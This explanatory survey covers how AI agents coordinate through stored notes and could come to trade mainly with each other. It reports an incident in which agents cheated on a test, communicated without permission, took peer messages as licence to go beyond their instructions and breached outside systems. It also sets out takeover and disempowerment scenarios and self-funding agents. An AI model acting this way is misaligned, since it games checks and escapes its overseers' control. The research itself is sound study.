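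The prompts also affected what agents wrote and how much. The main version told agents they were free to "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight", and one of their personality settings was dominance, which makes the orders and manifestos less surprising. Without the suggested goals, agents wrote less than half as many artifacts each. Agents encouraged to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected food and children, and their population died out after little more than one lifetime.

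### Did the agents invent trade?

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) studied whether agents would form economic relations if nobody prescribed a strategy. They placed six agents in each of 24 small worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a small amount each time it called its model. It could gain more by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day, and it dropped out if it ran out of energy.

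The setup made some kinds of trade easy by giving agents elections, public and private messages, and a command for sending energy. In some worlds, the election winner also decided who could work on the puzzles. But no rule told agents to lend, bargain or keep promises, or enforced their deals. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether agents would invent a means of exchange, and more about how they use one they already have.

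In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers, equal to about 14% of the energy they earned. Many of these kept a poorer agent running. Of 34 transfers to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next day's charge, 32 were enough to cover it. The agents also made 18 loans that the borrower repaid within a day.

Elections led to bargaining when the winner had power. In six worlds where the winner assigned the puzzles, agents promised access to them ten times and kept four of those promises. They made no such promises in six worlds where the winner had no power and the system assigned puzzles at random. One candidate offered another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won, and gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted breaking the promise.

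Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no puzzles, and its agents made no transfers. Zhang and Shang take this as a sign that trade needs production, but one world is weak evidence because two of the 12 main worlds had no transfers either.

The other, more informative comparisons each matched four worlds with four in which the election winner assigned the puzzles. When running out of energy had no consequences, transfers fell from 41 to 1. Agents still competed for the puzzles, with 36 promises of access and 89 contested elections. So they mostly sent energy when it mattered, which is hard to explain as just a habit of imitating markets.

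Changing the words had less effect on transfers, which remained about as common when Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive or replaced political terms with neutral symbols. But loans fell from 12 to 1 after each change, and promises of puzzles fell from 9 to 2 with the neutral symbols. All 12 loans came from two worlds, so chance could explain much of the drop in loans. Familiar language could still have prompted some of the more elaborate deals.

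A search of the agents' text alone found 169 possible promises, but it mistook requests and hypothetical remarks for commitments. Zhang and Shang therefore checked what agents wrote against what they did by matching messages with votes, assignments and changes in energy.

### The AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project with 27 agents, each based on a different model. The agents have their own computing environments, internet access and a group chat. The organisers set the goals, so communication between the agents is expected, but the agents have a lot of freedom in how they organise the work.

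Some agents appoint themselves leader, most often DeepSeek-V3.2. In January 2026, the organisers asked the agents to elect a leader, and all the GPT agents worked on infrastructure for the election instead. In another task, agents helped each other although they were supposed to be competing to sell merchandise.

The agents also write for agents that don't exist yet. Several have independently written onboarding guides for them. Claude Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace", a collection of 44,363 virtual rooms that record events, conversations and reflections. Many of the memories are distorted or missing, so a newcomer that relied on them could inherit the mistakes.

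These are examples rather than measurements. The organisers chose them after the OpenAI incident because they resembled it, and they acknowledge the benefit of hindsight. They also say that, unlike in that incident, they haven't seen agents abandon a stated goal to gain resources for the group.

### Moltbook: many posts, little conversation

Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and quickly became famous. Its agents discussed their own consciousness, published manifestos against humanity and founded Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans.

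*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of this came from people. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, often every four hours. If a person tells an agent to post, the gaps between its posts become less regular. Li measured this irregularity with the *coefficient of variation* (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. For gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours, the CoV is about 0.1. For gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours, it is about 1.4.

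Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including the religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent. Agents' habit of writing about "my human" matched wording in the site's instructions.

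The timing test is rough and probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − *p*), or about 0.7 when *p* is one half. The test would class that agent as ambiguous even if no human had intervened.

A 44-hour shutdown of the site could have a larger effect. Nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 1.5, so including the shutdown in the calculation could make a perfectly regular agent look human-influenced.

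Li used the same shutdown to validate the test, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of when regular agents returned. In one passage, they returned late because their owners had to log them in again, and in another, they returned early because they didn't need their owners' help.

The site's own records are stronger evidence of human involvement. Li recounts that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. The news outlet 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Four accounts, probably run by the same person or group, wrote about a third of all comments in Li's main count, almost all of them on one day.

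Most interaction was also shallow. About 94% of comments were direct replies to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that Moltbook's agents changed each other. The average topic of discussion soon settled, but individual posts stayed varied. Agents didn't adapt to feedback or to the agents they talked with. No lasting leaders appeared, and the influential members that agents named often didn't exist.

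Later studies give little reason to revise this picture. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tested whether common words persisted in 20 Moltbook communities more than chance would predict, and found no significant result in any of them. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a large number of replies is limited evidence of real interaction, and that researchers can't control the prompts or goals of agents on an open site, or what those agents read.

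### Notes that outlasted their writers

The largest documented case of coordination through stored files was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. Many were supposed to work alone, but some left notes in storage that others could read, and the notes grew into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents took part in breaching outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

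Nobody told the agents to set up a board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this kind of communication often began when an agent saved a note as a memory aid and other agents noticed it. OpenAI believes the tendency came from training in which agents worked together on the same task.

The tendency didn't depend on any particular set of notes. OpenAI erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the storage in early July, and agents had created new ones by 8 July. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the others.

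One agent's first message asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked for the first agent's notes. The first agent posted a file with its findings and unfinished projects. After reading it, the new agent skipped an inspection that the first had already done and began to organise the remaining work.

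That file meets all three conditions for an artifact chain. The board also helped agents that lost their own memory. If the system reset an agent to an earlier state, the messages it had posted remained.

METR estimates that the second agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, so Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) overstates its control by calling it "the new boss". The agent's influence did spread further when other agents passed on parts of their work. Of 30 randomly chosen runs, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the second agent.

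OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the incident. The others were cheating for a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, and communicating without permission. These patterns reinforced each other. An agent with an impossible task would find the board, where others were looking for a general way to cheat on the test, and join their search. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

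Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others treated messages from their peers as permission. One of these agents paused because it recognised that an action was outside its instructions, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the breach began, over 90% joined in. Some agents left the board, and some objected to particular steps. Agents on the board may not be typical, since only a small share of the agents OpenAI launched ever used it.

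A false belief spread the same way the goals did. Agents read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. They shared this conclusion on the board, and agents spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't included. None of this work improved their scores.

METR had six days to study over a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It warns that the model made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The agents did get in each other's way. They developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared work, but some ignored requests to pause.

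### What lasting records add

| Case | What lasted | Why agents might use it | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraLingua | Text on the grid | To find food and coordinate | Prompts suggested goals |
| Six-agent worlds | Energy balances and election results | To keep going and get work | Transfers and elections were part of the setup |
| AI Village | Notes, guides and code | To work on assigned goals | Organisers selected the examples |
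| Moltbook | Posts and comments | Little reason to return to them | Heavy human involvement |
| OpenAI incident | Notes and files | To get past impossible tasks | Earlier training in teamwork |

Unlike most direct messages, a stored note can reach agents that start later. Stored notes let a dispute in TerraLingua continue after all the agents that began it were gone, and let a new agent in the OpenAI incident continue another's unfinished work. They can also pass mistakes on to later agents.

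Small groups whose members stay together may not need shared documents. Zhang and Shang's six agents arranged loans and traded votes through messages, although the system kept a lasting record of the results. In TerraLingua's inert version, groups still formed norms by talking. The paper suggests that these norms probably didn't last, because later agents had no written version to consult.

Lasting records alone don't produce coordination either. Moltbook's posts stayed available, but its agents mostly responded to new ones, and few had a task that an old post could help with. In TerraLingua and the OpenAI incident, agents came across the records during their own work and needed something that was hard to get alone. METR also noticed that agents understood very short messages with little context, perhaps because about 95% of the agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks. The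 AI Village suggests that different models can also leave useful notes for each other, but nobody has compared copies of one model with a mix of models on the same task.

A fairer comparison would give several groups of agents the same difficult task. Some groups could only send messages, some could only leave files, and some could do both. Replacing half the agents partway through would show how much the files help newcomers. Adding a false note at the start would show whether later agents correct it or build on it.

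## Could machines come to produce mainly for other machines?

Machines could end up trading mostly with each other while people remain the only final buyers. For their production to stop depending on people, agents, or firms that no person directs, would have to keep their income and reinvest it. Many forecasts don't distinguish between these two claims, although the second is much stronger.

### Two ways to depend less on people

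Suppose a hydrologist pays $1 for flood alerts. The alert service spends 50 cents of that on river data from another agent's service, which spends 25 cents on a parser, and so on. Total sales come to

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = $2.

Half of that is trade between machines. More generally, if producers use up a share *a* of all output in making other output, the rest goes to final demand (purchases for the buyer's own ends), so

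total output = final demand/(1 − *a*).

| Share used up (*a*) | Total output per $1 of final demand | Trade between producers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2 | $1 |
| 0.9 | $10 | $9 |
| 0.99 | $100 | $99 |

When 99% of trade is between machines, total trade is 100 times what people buy, so all of it stops if people stop buying. This is still true if the hydrologist sends an agent to buy the alerts, because the agent is spending a person's money on what that person wants.

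For the second claim, the formula needs one more quantity. After producers have paid for their inputs, the rest of their revenue is income, which normally goes to people as wages or profits. Suppose that firms no person directs keep a share *k* of this income and spend it on expanding production. If people spend or invest everything they receive, then

total output = people's spending/[(1 − *a*)(1 − *k*)].

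With *a* and *k* both at 0.5, output is four times what people spend. As *k* approaches one, people's spending can shrink to almost nothing while output stays the same. Profits that human owners reinvest don't count towards *k*, because the owners can decide to spend the money on themselves instead.

*Agentic Web*, by Yang and colleagues, predicts closed loops but expects people to remain the end users, so these loops require only a high *a*. Other forecasts involve a high *k*.

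### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which *k* ends up close to one:

1. Technology companies sell software that can manage other companies. Managers hand over nearly all of their work to it, and firms that don't automate fall behind.
2. Automated firms negotiate faster than others, so they increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction, property and utilities. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from firms outside it.
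3. One of these firms develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of the firms.
4. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to show in court that the firms harm anyone.
5. People eventually agree that the firms are not serving their interests, but by then they depend on them and can't stop them. The firms use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people can no longer survive.

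Critch tells several versions of this story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand more reports from the firms. Countries with looser rules then attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries either relax their rules or lose influence.

Critch therefore blames competitive pressure more than any one firm or AI system, and calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic". A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Similarly, if a government shut down one firm in the production web, a rival would take over its business. Critch wants developers to build systems that care about people's survival, and companies and countries to find ways to compete less fiercely.

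The story assumes that firms quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. One reader of the post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation. These delays might not change the direction of the process but would give people more time to respond.

### Would a loyal firm fall behind?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), replied in the comments that the story doesn't explain how the owners lose their money. An automated firm loyal to its shareholders, he argued, can join the same web, work just as fast and reinvest just as much. Competition may force it to save most of its income, but it can still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders ask. If it refuses, it was never properly aligned with them. In the formula's terms, Christiano expects *a* could rise a lot while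 *k* stays near zero.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can gradually reduce it. In his example, an automated chief executive at first regularly checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this because rival companies are doing the same. All the boards would prefer that everyone slow down, but they fail to agree on it.

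Critch also points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Small departures, like errors in an artifact chain, compound this way only if nobody corrects them. Christiano expects that an aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading.

Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about how much it costs a firm to stay loyal to its owners. Christiano thinks the cost is extremely low once developers can align a single AI system with a single owner. Critch agrees that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thinks firms that ignore human values could gain a decisive lead early.

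There is some evidence that companies relax their checks under pressure. Faros AI's customers, for example, merged more pull requests without review when they used AI most. But these companies still own the software and whatever it earns, so this evidence supports only the first half of Critch's argument.

Christiano also argues that people would lose ground very slowly even if their rivals saved more. If the average owner saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third.)

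People's share of the economy would depend heavily on how much less they save than independent machine firms do. Christiano puts today's global savings rate at about 25%. If people kept saving at that rate while the firms saved all their income, the firms' wealth would grow 10,000-fold in the time that people's wealth grew tenfold. People would be richer than today but would own a tiny share of the economy. Christiano answers that people could save more, because they could live well on a small part of a much larger income, and that governments could tax the firms.

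Another commenter doubted that governments would let the process get that far, arguing that a few large powers control most of the world's economy and have regulated companies for much less serious reasons. The commenter added that these powers' AI advisers, if honest, would warn them of the danger. Critch was less confident, and estimated at least a 10% chance that competing societies would lose control of their technology in this way this century, leading to human extinction.

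### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and decision-makers. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each role, institutions have less reason to take people's interests into account. The losses reinforce each other, since people who no longer earn wages may have less political influence to protect their remaining income. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power.

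*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises what is probably the best objection, that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to capital owners, who are human. If they earn wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax any surplus. Competition also doesn't require AI systems to own anything, because a person could match any rival by letting an AI system invest their money unsupervised.

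On this view, a few people would probably end up owning nearly everything. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The estimate is rough, since the author spent only a couple of days on the question. If power did become this concentrated, machines would still be producing for people, but for so few that this would be little comfort to anyone without capital.

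Ownership might also protect people less than the objection implies. Investors may struggle to hold a fair share of an economy that is changing very quickly, and an owner who no longer understands a company can't easily tell whether it is acting in their interests. If AI systems make every decision about a fund and its owner never withdraws money or intervenes, the fund behaves much as if the machines owned it.

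The essay also describes a way everyone could lose power. Hundreds of companies sell AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Using them gives a competitive advantage, and people gradually adopt beliefs that justify their use, such as that an AI system is entitled to spend some resources on its own aims. In this scenario, *k* rises because people allow it to, so public attitudes matter as much as economics.

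In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out organised opposition. The feedback loops in their scenario only make the problem worse, whereas real societies also react against new technology through political movements and conflict. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the opposition would succeed. Jedlička also expects that such conflict could itself be very disruptive.

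### An economy with a fence around it

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) focus more on how to contain trade between agents. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with each other. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and it can be more or less *permeable*, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. They believe the world is heading for a large, permeable agent economy that nobody planned.

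They worry most that a crisis among agents could spread before people can react. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped wipe out about $1 trillion in roughly 15 minutes. Among other measures, they propose giving agents their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. If prices in the agents' markets collapsed, the controls would limit the damage elsewhere.

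They also expect unequal results when agents bargain for people. More capable agents tend to get better deals, and agents can negotiate far more often than people can, so small advantages could add up. Both people could still benefit from a deal. For example, if their agents want the same holiday accommodation, one agent could give way in exchange for payment and spend the money on something its user wants more.

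Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, since people need to get something out of it. But every connection that makes it useful is also a way for a crisis to spread. Each user has a reason to want easy exchange between the two currencies, and no single company or government decides how permeable the whole system is.

An advantage of permeability is that when an agent economy sells to people, human buyers still influence what it makes. A sealed agent economy would have no human buyers, so it would need a *k* of one to keep going.

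### Machines that make more machines

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) uses a model from the economists Ely and Szentes to show how production could turn away from people without any firm planning it. In the model, AI systems can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" systems tend to copy themselves faster than others, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from normal ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, and AI systems end up producing only more AI systems while people consume nothing.

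A simplified example shows why a small difference is enough. Suppose 999 normal systems each replace themselves with one copy per generation, while a single mutant and its descendants average 1.1 copies each. The mutants outnumber the normal systems after 73 generations. If a generation lasts a week, that takes less than a year and a half.

The result depends on buyers being unable to spot the mutants. An owner whose machines keep multiplying but deliver fewer goods would have good reason to investigate. Even an imperfect test could help if people repeated it often and removed the systems that failed. The model is more convincing for things that are easy to copy and nobody checks. For example, the instruction to run the nonexistent package `react-codeshift` spread widely even though it was useless.

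Hadfield and Koh also consider agents that shop for people. The agents' mistakes have little effect on prices in a large market if they are independent and average out to zero. But if many agents share a bias, prices may no longer reflect what people want. Catal and colleagues found such a bias in models that favoured their own providers' services. Final demand would still come from people, but producers would be responding partly to the agents' biases.

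They don't present any of this as a forecast. They say that there is too little evidence about how AI agents behave to assume that standard economic models apply to them, and that the outcome depends on which rules and institutions people build.

### What agents pay each other today

Agents need a way to make very small payments before they can trade with each other on a large scale. Card networks are poorly suited to this. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) notes that Stripe's standard charge for an online card payment in the US is 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent request for data would be about 30 times the price of the request.

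The most widely used alternative is x402, a protocol named after the web error code for "Payment Required". When an agent requests a paid resource, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in a *stablecoin*, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. An intermediary called a *facilitator* then records the payment on a *blockchain*, a shared public ledger, and covers the transaction fee.

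In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. Solana, another blockchain, had a further 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million, although that count is less precise.

Most of these payments are not evidence of trade between independent parties. Anyone can pay themselves millions of times at almost no cost, because the facilitator covers the fees. The usual signs of fake trading don't help much either, since a real agent may also make thousands of identical payments at regular intervals. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control. They traced which wallets had received money from the same source, grouped the linked ones together, and sorted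 the payments as follows:

| What the record shows | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money only circulates within a closed group | 21.2% |
| Internal: both wallets belong to the same linked group | 63.8% |
| Unattributed: no known link between the payer and the recipient | 15.0% |

The fictitious payments account for 54% of the money, which leaves at most $20.3 million of possibly genuine trade. The true figure may be lower, because the $20.3 million includes the internal payments, some of which may be a company moving money between its own customers' wallets. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could identify. Over 280 days, that is about $670 a day, less than a third of what OpenAI's median researcher used in AI each day in October.

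The range is wide because the public record shows little about a payment's purpose. It doesn't distinguish a developer's test from an attempt to earn rewards for being active, or show whether the payer was an agent or a simple script. Even identifying x402 payments takes some guesswork. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that on the blockchain they look the same as other transfers authorised in the same way, and treats its count as an upper limit. Ling and colleagues narrowed their count to known facilitators, which removed less than 3% of the payments but 94% of the original $772 million.

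The services on offer also seem to attract few customers. A catalogue run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase listed 25,163 paid resources on Base, but payments for them would go to just 811 recipients. Two sites had generated more than three-quarters of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. Of the recipients, 624 had received a payment, and only 249 had earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 computers that host the resources, 52% responded with a working request for payment.

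Agents may buy more than the x402 figures show. A company whose agents use a paid API often gets a monthly bill, and that spending never appears on a blockchain. The data also end in June, and agents' work on GitHub grew quickly after that. But the x402 figures don't show that a large machine economy already exists.

They can't be used to estimate *a* or *k* either. For *a*, researchers would need to know whether the buyer used the purchase to make something else for sale. For *k*, they would need to know who controls the money afterwards. In a self-sustaining machine economy, the same money could circulate among agents without reaching a person. Ling and colleagues conclude that the money in the closed groups on Base is mostly operators' own capital being recirculated, though at first glance the groups look like such an economy.

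### Who owns what an agent earns?

At present, an agent's earnings normally belong to the person or company behind it. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, explains that agents have no legal identity, so they can't open a bank account or sign a binding contract. Even a company set up for an agent to run still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. Legally, *k* is therefore close to zero.

However, a program can control money without legally owning it. Anyone with a blockchain wallet's private key, a kind of password, can spend the money in it, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person can. Xu proposes that agents use such wallets to earn digital currency for their services and pay for their own computing power and electricity, with no person handling the money. The hardware would protect an agent's key so that even the owner of the computer running the agent couldn't easily take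 it.

An agent like this could keep operating after everyone had forgotten about it, as long as it earned enough to cover its costs. It would be a small example of *k* above zero. Xu presents it as a design and doesn't report any agent that supports itself this way. If such an agent's only customers were people or firms working for people, it would still depend on human demand.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make agents accountable. One is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. The agent's earnings would then presumably have a human owner too. But few legal systems hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an agent told only to "go make $1 million" could do many things its owner never imagined.

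The other way is to treat an agent as a legal person, as the law already does with companies. People could then sue the agent itself, but a court could make it pay damages only if it had assets of its own. A rule meant to make agents accountable would therefore also let them accumulate wealth and reinvest it. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring each agent to hold enough to cover the harm it might cause and to pay anything beyond that to a human owner.

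## How can a chain be traced, checked and stopped?

Suppose the river parser has a fault. When a station reports no level, the parser fills the gap with the next station's level, so the flood-alert service has stored wrong levels for weeks. An agent could fix the parser in minutes, but repairing everything that came from it would take much longer because nobody has a complete list.

### What a repair involves

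The maintainer first has to find everyone who uses the parser. The registry can list packages that declare it as a dependency, but that list would omit the skill, which only calls the parser from a script, and the service, which gets it only through the skill. It would also omit private projects and renamed copies.

The maintainer also needs to know which version each user has. If the fault first appeared in version 1.3, anyone still on 1.2 is safe. But a service that installed "the latest version" in March may have no record of which version that was.

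Withdrawing the faulty version stops new installations, but it can also break projects that need it, as the removal of left-pad did. Maintainers therefore often publish a corrected version and mark the old one as faulty. Neither step changes the copies people already have. References can also remain after a warning. Jia and colleagues found a skill that still pointed to `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server that security researchers had reported as malicious. Other skills in the same repository depended on that skill.

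Fixing the parser doesn't correct the levels already in the database. The service's owner has to work out which levels came from the faulty version, run the original bulletins through the new one, and decide whether to tell people who received a wrong alert. The levels can be recalculated only if someone kept the bulletins.

Whether a registry can withdraw a skill depends on where the skill's files are stored. For *Malicious Or Not* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three registries in March 2026. One registry, ClawHub, stores the skills it lists, so it can remove a skill for all future users. The other two, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, mostly link to skills on GitHub. They can delete those listings, but the skills remain on GitHub.

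Registries that point to GitHub face another risk. If an account owner changes the account's name, someone else may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the address the registry still lists. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over this way, including one with 2,032 downloads. They reserved the old account names to protect users and reported the problem to the registries.

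### What each record proves

Several kinds of record can help with a repair, but each answers a different question.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Which components the maker lists in a product | Whether the list is complete |
| Typed dependency list | Which skills, packages and services an artifact needs, each under its own heading | Which version a particular user installed |
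| Lock file | Which exact versions an installation should use | Whether those versions work correctly |
| Signature | Who published a file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the file was sound to begin with |
| Build record | Which source files and process produced an artifact | Whether the source files were right |

A publisher makes a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The faulty parser could have a valid signature, because the hydrologist's agent did publish it. An attacker who steals the private key can also sign malicious files. ClawHub had proposed signatures for skills but had not introduced them by the end of May 2026.

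For the flood-alert service, the most useful record would be the parser version that produced each level, stored beside that level. The owner could then find all the suspect levels with one search. A build record for an agent's work could also list the model and the artifacts the agent read. Recording the model would help with datasets, since a hidden trait may be easier to find in the model that made a dataset than in the data.

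### Why skills are hard to record

*SkillBOM* is a bill of materials for skills. The program that Jia and colleagues used to map skills' dependencies writes its results in this format. Each skill gets its own identifier, because names alone are unreliable. Each link has a type, which distinguishes a package that a skill installs from a service that it calls. The format is compatible with SPDX and CycloneDX, two established standards for software, so companies can use tools they already have.

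The dependency graph is hard to fill in from prose. The program keeps uncertain matches as notes and leaves them out of the graph, which avoids false links but can miss real ones. The river skill's pointer to the guide would probably not count as a link, since the guide is not a skill, package or service.

Services are even harder to trace. A SkillBOM can record that a skill calls a river-data service, but not what that service depends on. It also describes the service as it was on one date, and the operator can change the service the next day without giving it a new version number. To reconstruct what happened, a user would need the operator's history of the service or saved copies of its answers.

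Copying also destroys records. Jia and colleagues cite a complaint from Claude Code users that circulating copies of skills no longer show the original repository, path or version. They recommend that skill authors record this information in a lock file and that registries require typed dependency lists. They also want an audit command that searches a skill's whole dependency graph for known vulnerabilities. Such a command could warn the flood service's owner about the parser, but only after somebody had reported the fault.

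### How registries screen skills

ClawHub runs three detectors on each skill. *Static analysis* searches the files for risky patterns, such as commands that delete data. VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and web-reputation services. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to assess what the instructions would allow an agent to do. Another language model then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious, based on these results and other information such as where the skill came from.

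*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) compared three detectors on 67,453 skills from a snapshot on 31 May 2026. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of them, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one detector. Only 0.69% of all skills in the study were flagged by all three.

Some disagreement is reasonable because the detectors look for different things. Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind ClawHub, go further and argue that each detector has its own specialty. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. But SkillSpector had no result for 192 of them and flagged all 14 it assessed, so the low figure is not a good measure of what it can detect.

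Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement elsewhere. Between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills failed, depending on the scanner and the registry. They also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, or 31%, but all five flagged only 33.

### Why a flagged share is not a rate of malice

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 45 malicious skills and 995 harmless ones, which is 10.4% of all skills, although only 0.5% are malicious.

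Many flags also describe what a skill can do without implying bad intent. One ClawHub skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the login from their desktop session. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but the registry labelled it clean because the skill openly describes what it does. ClawHub labelled 37.8% of skills suspicious but only 0.3% malicious. These labels are automatic and no person has confirmed them, and "malicious" can cover tools the registry refuses to distribute, such as a skill for getting past websites' bot detection.

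*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub had labeled over 30% of 26,502 skills suspicious or malicious. Many of the publishers with the largest numbers of risky skills were companies with no apparent bad intent, and their numbers were high mostly because they published more skills.

To check how many alarms were justified, Holzbauer and colleagues looked at the repositories around flagged skills. They started with skills that both the Cisco scanner and their own language-model check had flagged as dangerous, and examined 2,887 pairs of a skill and its repository. A model compared each skill with the surrounding code and documentation. The repository itself looked suspicious in only 15 cases (0.52%).

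That figure does not measure the share of skills that are malicious either. The model read only short extracts from each repository, and an attacker could surround a malicious skill with plausible code. The test also left out the skills from ClawHub, which had the highest flagged share. Two researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and considered them all harmless. But even if one in ten were malicious, a random sample of 18 would contain none about 15% of the time.

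False alarms are an even bigger problem for chains than for single skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19.3% of skills on skills.sh were flagged, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. If flags were independent, 88% of chains with ten skills would contain at least one flagged skill. A rule that blocked every chain with a flagged skill would block nearly all long chains.

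These scanners would probably miss the faulty parser, because it does nothing dangerous. Finding its fault requires an admission test with the right bulletins. Koc and colleagues think the most accurate way to assess a skill's risk is to run it in an isolated environment, but that doing this for a whole registry is expensive.

### What maintenance misses

A fault also lasts longer if nobody updates the artifacts that depend on it. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, examined 84,200 skills on GitHub and 750,898 related commits. Only 35.2% of the skills included steps for checking a result, and 49.6% explained what to do if something failed. A checking step in the river skill, such as comparing a few levels with the original bulletin, might have exposed the parser's fault on the first day.

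People changed 58.5% of these skills fewer than five times after creating them. The sample included only skills with more than three commits, so most of this group probably had three or four changes. The study therefore leaves out most skills that people rarely or never update, so the typical skill gets even less attention. A simple skill may not need many changes, so a low count doesn't always mean neglect. But 83.1% of the gaps between changes were under a week, so much of the work on a skill seems to come in short bursts.

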